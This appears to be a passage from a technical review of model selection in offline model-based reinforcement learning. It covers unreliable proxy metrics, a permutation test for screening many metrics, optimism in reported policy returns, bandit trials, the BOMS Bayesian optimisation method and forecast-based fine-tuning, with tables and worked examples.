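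- **Dependence on scale.** In the two-number example, a network could store the first number at three times its size and make exactly the same predictions. ROF would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Halving the size of the model's recurrent state, its memory of earlier steps, raised ROF by 0.098, and nearly all of that change disappeared once the team corrected for scale. A developer therefore cannot use the original measure to compare architectures.
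- **A wrong assumption about corrections.** The team added errors to the latent state and then let the network correct itself with real observations. After ten steps, 64–93% of the error remained in observable directions and only 11–17% in the others. The argument for a low ROF had assumed that observations keep the observable directions accurate.

Correcting for scale did not make the proxy reliable. For each task, the table shows the range of within-run rank correlations between ROF and the planner's return across eight runs. Reacher is the two-joint arm from the earlier planning experiments. This comparison uses ROF averaged over both successful and failed episodes.

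| Task | Original ROF | ROF corrected for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | −0.55 to +0.32 | +0.03 to +0.77 |
| Reacher | +0.26 to +0.87 | −0.73 to −0.40 |

High values of the corrected measure were associated with high returns on the lunar lander but low returns on Reacher, so a developer with a new task would not know whether to prefer high or low values.

### Screening many metrics on few runs

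Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for another proxy among 27 metrics logged in every run, including validation losses, multi-step prediction errors and several properties of the linearised model. They reduced each metric's curve over training to four numbers: its mean, its last value, its largest fall from an earlier peak, and the difference between its last and first values. The best of these 108 candidates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the planner's performance across 17 runs.

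A correlation that high is much less impressive when found among 108 candidate metrics than it would be for a metric chosen in advance. In a smaller example with five runs, there are 120 possible rankings. Ten of them have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value with the ranking by performance, so a metric unrelated to performance reaches 0.9 by chance about 8% of the time. With ten unrelated and independent metrics, at least one reaches it 58% of the time, and with 108 it is almost certain that at least one will.

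With 17 runs, a single unrelated metric exceeds 0.48 in size about 5% of the time. If the 108 candidates were independent, about five would exceed 0.48, and the largest correlation would typically be around 0.64. But the candidates are not independent, because four of them come from each metric and many of the metrics measure similar things. A permutation test on the maximum takes this overlap into account without having to estimate it:

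1. Compute the correlation of all 108 candidates with performance across the 17 runs, and record the largest in size.
2. Shuffle the 17 performance figures among the runs, and leave each run's 108 candidate values as they are. This removes any real link with performance but keeps the relationships between the candidates.
3. Compute all 108 correlations again and record the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The recorded maxima show how high the best candidate scores when no candidate has any predictive value.
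5. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed, and compare the original maximum with it.

The shuffle test should cover all 108 candidate metrics, because the researchers would have reported whichever one came out on top. Testing only the winner would show how often that one metric reaches 0.82 by chance, not how often the best of the 108 does.

The study's thresholds ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, and no candidate passed. In a further check on 12 new training runs, the best candidate's correlation fell from 0.82 to −0.17 in one comparison and −0.09 in another.

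The test cannot rule out a weaker proxy, because a metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would reach even the lowest of these thresholds only about one time in twenty. For 108 independent candidates, raising the number of runs from 17 to 50 would lower the threshold from about 0.8 to about 0.5. But each run requires training a model and measuring its planner's return at many checkpoints, so searching for a good proxy can take far more trials than choosing one policy would.

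The evidence also comes mainly from one task and one type of world model. On Reacher, the planner's return never collapsed, and in the original run it rose almost steadily throughout training, so keeping the model with the lowest validation loss would have done little harm. Smolyanskiy had pointed out that the current observation and action predict the reward almost perfectly on Reacher but leave about 71% of its variance unexplained on the lunar lander. It is unknown whether this difference causes the collapse, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a new task will behave like Reacher or the lunar lander.

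### Measuring the winner again

The first version also compared policies trained inside the world model with one trained directly in the simulator. Smolyanskiy used the world model from epoch 280, which the combined score had picked, and saved 20 versions during policy training. Each flew 100 episodes, and the best averaged +217.5. The paper reported this as a lead of about 24 points over the simulator-trained policy, which scored +193.0. When Smolyanskiy and Shock flew that best version on fresh episodes, it averaged +189.5, which was 28 points lower and below the simulator-trained policy's score.

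This is the optimism that Smith and Winkler described, but in measured returns rather than estimates. If 20 equally good policies each ran for 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 100 between episodes, the highest score would overstate that policy's true return by about 19 points on average. The other 9 points of the 28-point drop could easily be noise in the second measurement. The rival's +193.0 was also the highest score in its training run, so it would probably fall on fresh episodes too.

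Rerunning the winning policy on new episodes removes the selection bias from its reported score but does not improve the choice of policy. Researchers have to report the new score, whatever it is. If they pick another policy because the first one scored lower than they hoped, that policy also needs to be rerun on new episodes.

The first version's comparison left out the real experience used to choose the policy. It counted 180,916 real steps for the model-based policy, which is the size of the log, and about 11.8 million for the competing policy. Testing the 20 saved versions of the model-based policy took another 2,000 real episodes, more than twice the number in the log.

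Testing one checkpoint over many episodes is no substitute for testing many checkpoints. In the study of LeWorldModel's long-distance planning, Singh found that the planner did better when the goal was in the agent's own room than when it was equally far away in the other room. Singh had registered the hypothesis in advance, and the p-value was $3.4\times10^{-8}$. On another checkpoint, the planner did 6.4 percentage points worse when the goal was in the agent's own room. The p-value accounted for variation between episodes on the first checkpoint, but not for variation between checkpoints.

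### Spending trials with a bandit

Some developers can run a few trials before choosing a policy to deploy. A robotics team can test on its own hardware, and a shop can show a new recommendation policy to 1% of its customers. They have to decide which candidates to try and how often. Testing each one equally often wastes trials on plainly bad policies.

Jackson and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate policy is a machine, and one real episode is one play. Their rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each policy a score equal to its average return so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the policy gets more trials. The next episode goes to the policy with the highest score. In the classical version, for returns between 0 and 1, the score after $N$ episodes in total is

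$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average return of policy $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of its trials. Suppose 20 episodes have taken place. A policy with an average of 0.6 over ten trials scores 1.37, and a policy with an average of 0.5 over four trials scores 1.72, so the second goes next. When the trials run out, the developer deploys the policy that the bandit estimates to be best.

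The team used this rule when it compared ten algorithms, with eight policies in each search. The bandit sampled from returns stored in advance, and after each episode the team recorded the true average return of the policy the bandit rated best.

On some datasets, the true return of the favoured policy fell for a while as the number of trials increased. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", their term for policies with a lower average return than the good ones but a higher maximum.

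Trying more policies once each can lead to a worse choice. In one example, four of eight policies always return 80. The other four, the distractors, return 100 in a fifth of episodes and 40 in the rest, so they average 52. The developer tries the policies once each in random order and favours the one with the highest return so far. The favoured policy is a distractor 31% of the time after three trials and 59% after all eight, because one lucky episode is enough to put a distractor ahead. The favoured policy's average return falls from 71 to 63. The developer needs repeated trials of the same policies to tell the two kinds apart.

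The fall was larger when Jackson and colleagues put more candidates into the bandit, so they advise limiting the number of candidates to suit the number of trials. Regret@k assumes that a trial reveals a policy's true return, so with one noisy episode per policy, trying the proxy's top five can give a worse result than regret@5 implies.

### Using similarity between dynamics models

A bandit learns about each policy separately. In a model-based system, many candidates are similar, such as dynamics models saved a few epochs apart, so a trial of one gives some information about the others. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to reduce the number of trials.

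They first checked how well a developer could do with the log alone. For each task they collected 150 dynamics models from MOPO's training and compared the returns of policies trained in three of them: the one that produced the best policy, the one with the lowest validation loss, and the one whose policy had the highest FQE estimate. The table shows the returns for logs from half-trained policies.

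| Task | Best of 150 models | Lowest validation loss | Highest FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker2d | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

Selecting by validation loss gave up about 10% of the available return on half-cheetah and 99% on Walker2d. Selecting by fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave up about 10% on Walker2d and 76% on Hopper.

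Their method, BOMS, is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest point of a function that is expensive to measure. Here the function gives the real return of the policy trained in each dynamics model. BOMS repeats four steps:

1. Choose a dynamics model, at random the first time.
2. Train a policy in it and run the policy for a few real episodes.
3. Use the results so far to predict the return of every untested model, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
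4. Choose the model with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted return plus a multiple of the uncertainty.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar models lead to similar returns. The similarity between two models is $k=\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is a distance between them and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls as $d$ grows. To compute $d$, BOMS takes 1,000 states from the log, applies the actions of the policy it has just trained, and averages the difference between the two models' predictions of the next state and reward.

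Suppose the first model's policy returns 1 on a scale where typical returns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An untested model with a similarity of 0.9 to the first then has a predicted return of 0.9 and an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$. Another, with a similarity of 0.2, has a predicted return of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.98. Adding each model's uncertainty to its predicted return gives 1.34 and 1.18, so BOMS tries the more similar model next. If the first policy had returned −1, the sums would be −0.46 and 0.78, and BOMS would try the less similar one instead.

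Yang and colleagues support this distance with a bound on the difference between two policies' real returns. The bound is weaker than it looks because one of its terms is the first policy's advantage over the behaviour policy. The first policy's return cancels from both sides, leaving only a limit on how far the second policy can fall below the behaviour policy. The evidence that similar models produce similar returns is therefore mainly experimental. On almost every task, this distance did better than four alternatives, including one that compared the networks' weights directly. Comparing predictions one step ahead worked better than comparing them over 5 or 20 steps.

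The next table gives the regret of each method on a scale where 0 is the return of the best of the 150 models and 100 is a return of zero. Each test of a policy used 5 episodes for locomotion and 20 shorter ones for the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen. The pen averages are calculated from the results for the three logs.

| Task | Validation loss | FQE | BOMS, 5 policies tested | 10 tested | 20 tested |
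|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, nine logs | 46.5 | 42.2 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 15.7 |
| Turning a pen, three logs | 40.5 | 66.9 | 41.5 | 35.9 | 26.5 |
| Opening a door, one log | 66.7 | 86.4 | 57.7 | 51.5 | 39.6 |

BOMS beat both offline selectors on 8 of the 13 logs after five tests and on 11 after 20. On the locomotion tasks, five tests take at most 25,000 steps, or 2.5% of the million steps in the log, and 20 tests take at most 10%. BOMS also saves computing time because it trains a policy only for the models it tests. A related 2021 method from Konyushova and colleagues chooses among finished policies, so the developer must train them all first.

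Results varied widely between logs. On one Walker2d log, regret was still 74.3 after 20 tests, while FQE had reached 19.4 without any. BOMS also requires choosing a weight for the reward difference in $d$. On the half-trained Walker2d log, regret after five tests was 2.6 with a weight of 1, 36.7 with 10 and 61.6 with 0.1, though the differences had mostly disappeared by 20 tests. Yang and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 and consider its influence small, but the choice would matter to a developer who can run only five tests.

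BOMS does not protect against a dangerous policy during the trials. Yang and colleagues suggest combining it with rules that stop an episode early or hand control back to a trusted policy. On the insulin ward, a clinician could approve each dose, but the trial would then measure the policy and the clinician together.

### Choosing which policy to fine-tune

A developer who runs trials can use the new data to help identify the best candidate policy and to train the candidates further. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to divide a fixed number of steps between candidates when every trial serves both purposes.

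They trained 16 candidates per log, using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates each. Each round of fine-tuning used 4,000 real steps for training and 1,000 for measuring the return. After each round, their method fits a straight line to the candidate's last three measured returns and extends it three rounds ahead. The forecast's uncertainty is larger when those returns have been erratic. The method then subtracts each candidate's forecast from the best return found so far, divides the difference by the forecast's uncertainty, and fine-tunes the candidate with the lowest score. If the best return so far is 50, a candidate with a forecast of 45 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 2.5. Another with a forecast of 30 and an uncertainty of 20 scores 1, so it gets the next round.

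The table shows average scores over 23 logs from simulated mazes, arms and walking robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy obtainable by fine-tuning any of the 16 candidates for the same number of steps.

| Strategy | 1,000,000 real steps | 750,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 | 28.9 |
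| Fine-tune one random candidate | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tune by forecast | 82.3 | 76.6 |

Fine-tuning a random candidate did much better than picking the best one and leaving it unchanged. With this many steps, a candidate's ability to improve mattered more than its initial return, and none of the usual offline proxies measures that ability. Bozkurt and colleagues set every candidate's starting forecast to the return of a random policy, because they consider off-policy estimates too inaccurate.

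Splitting the steps equally worked well on easy tasks, with scores near 100 for balancing a pendulum and reaching for a target. On Hopper it scored only 33.8, because no candidate got the long fine-tuning it needed to improve. Forecasting scored 87.2 there. Forecasting does poorly when no candidate shows early progress, because it then moves from one to the next until the steps run out. With 750,000 steps, it did worse than fine-tuning one random candidate on 3 of the 23 logs, all with walking or running robots.

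These experiments used far more real experience than the BOMS experiments. A million steps is as many as most of the logs contained, and ten times as many as the pendulum logs contained. A developer who can run only 25,000 steps could complete five rounds, too few to fine-tune each of the 16 candidates once.
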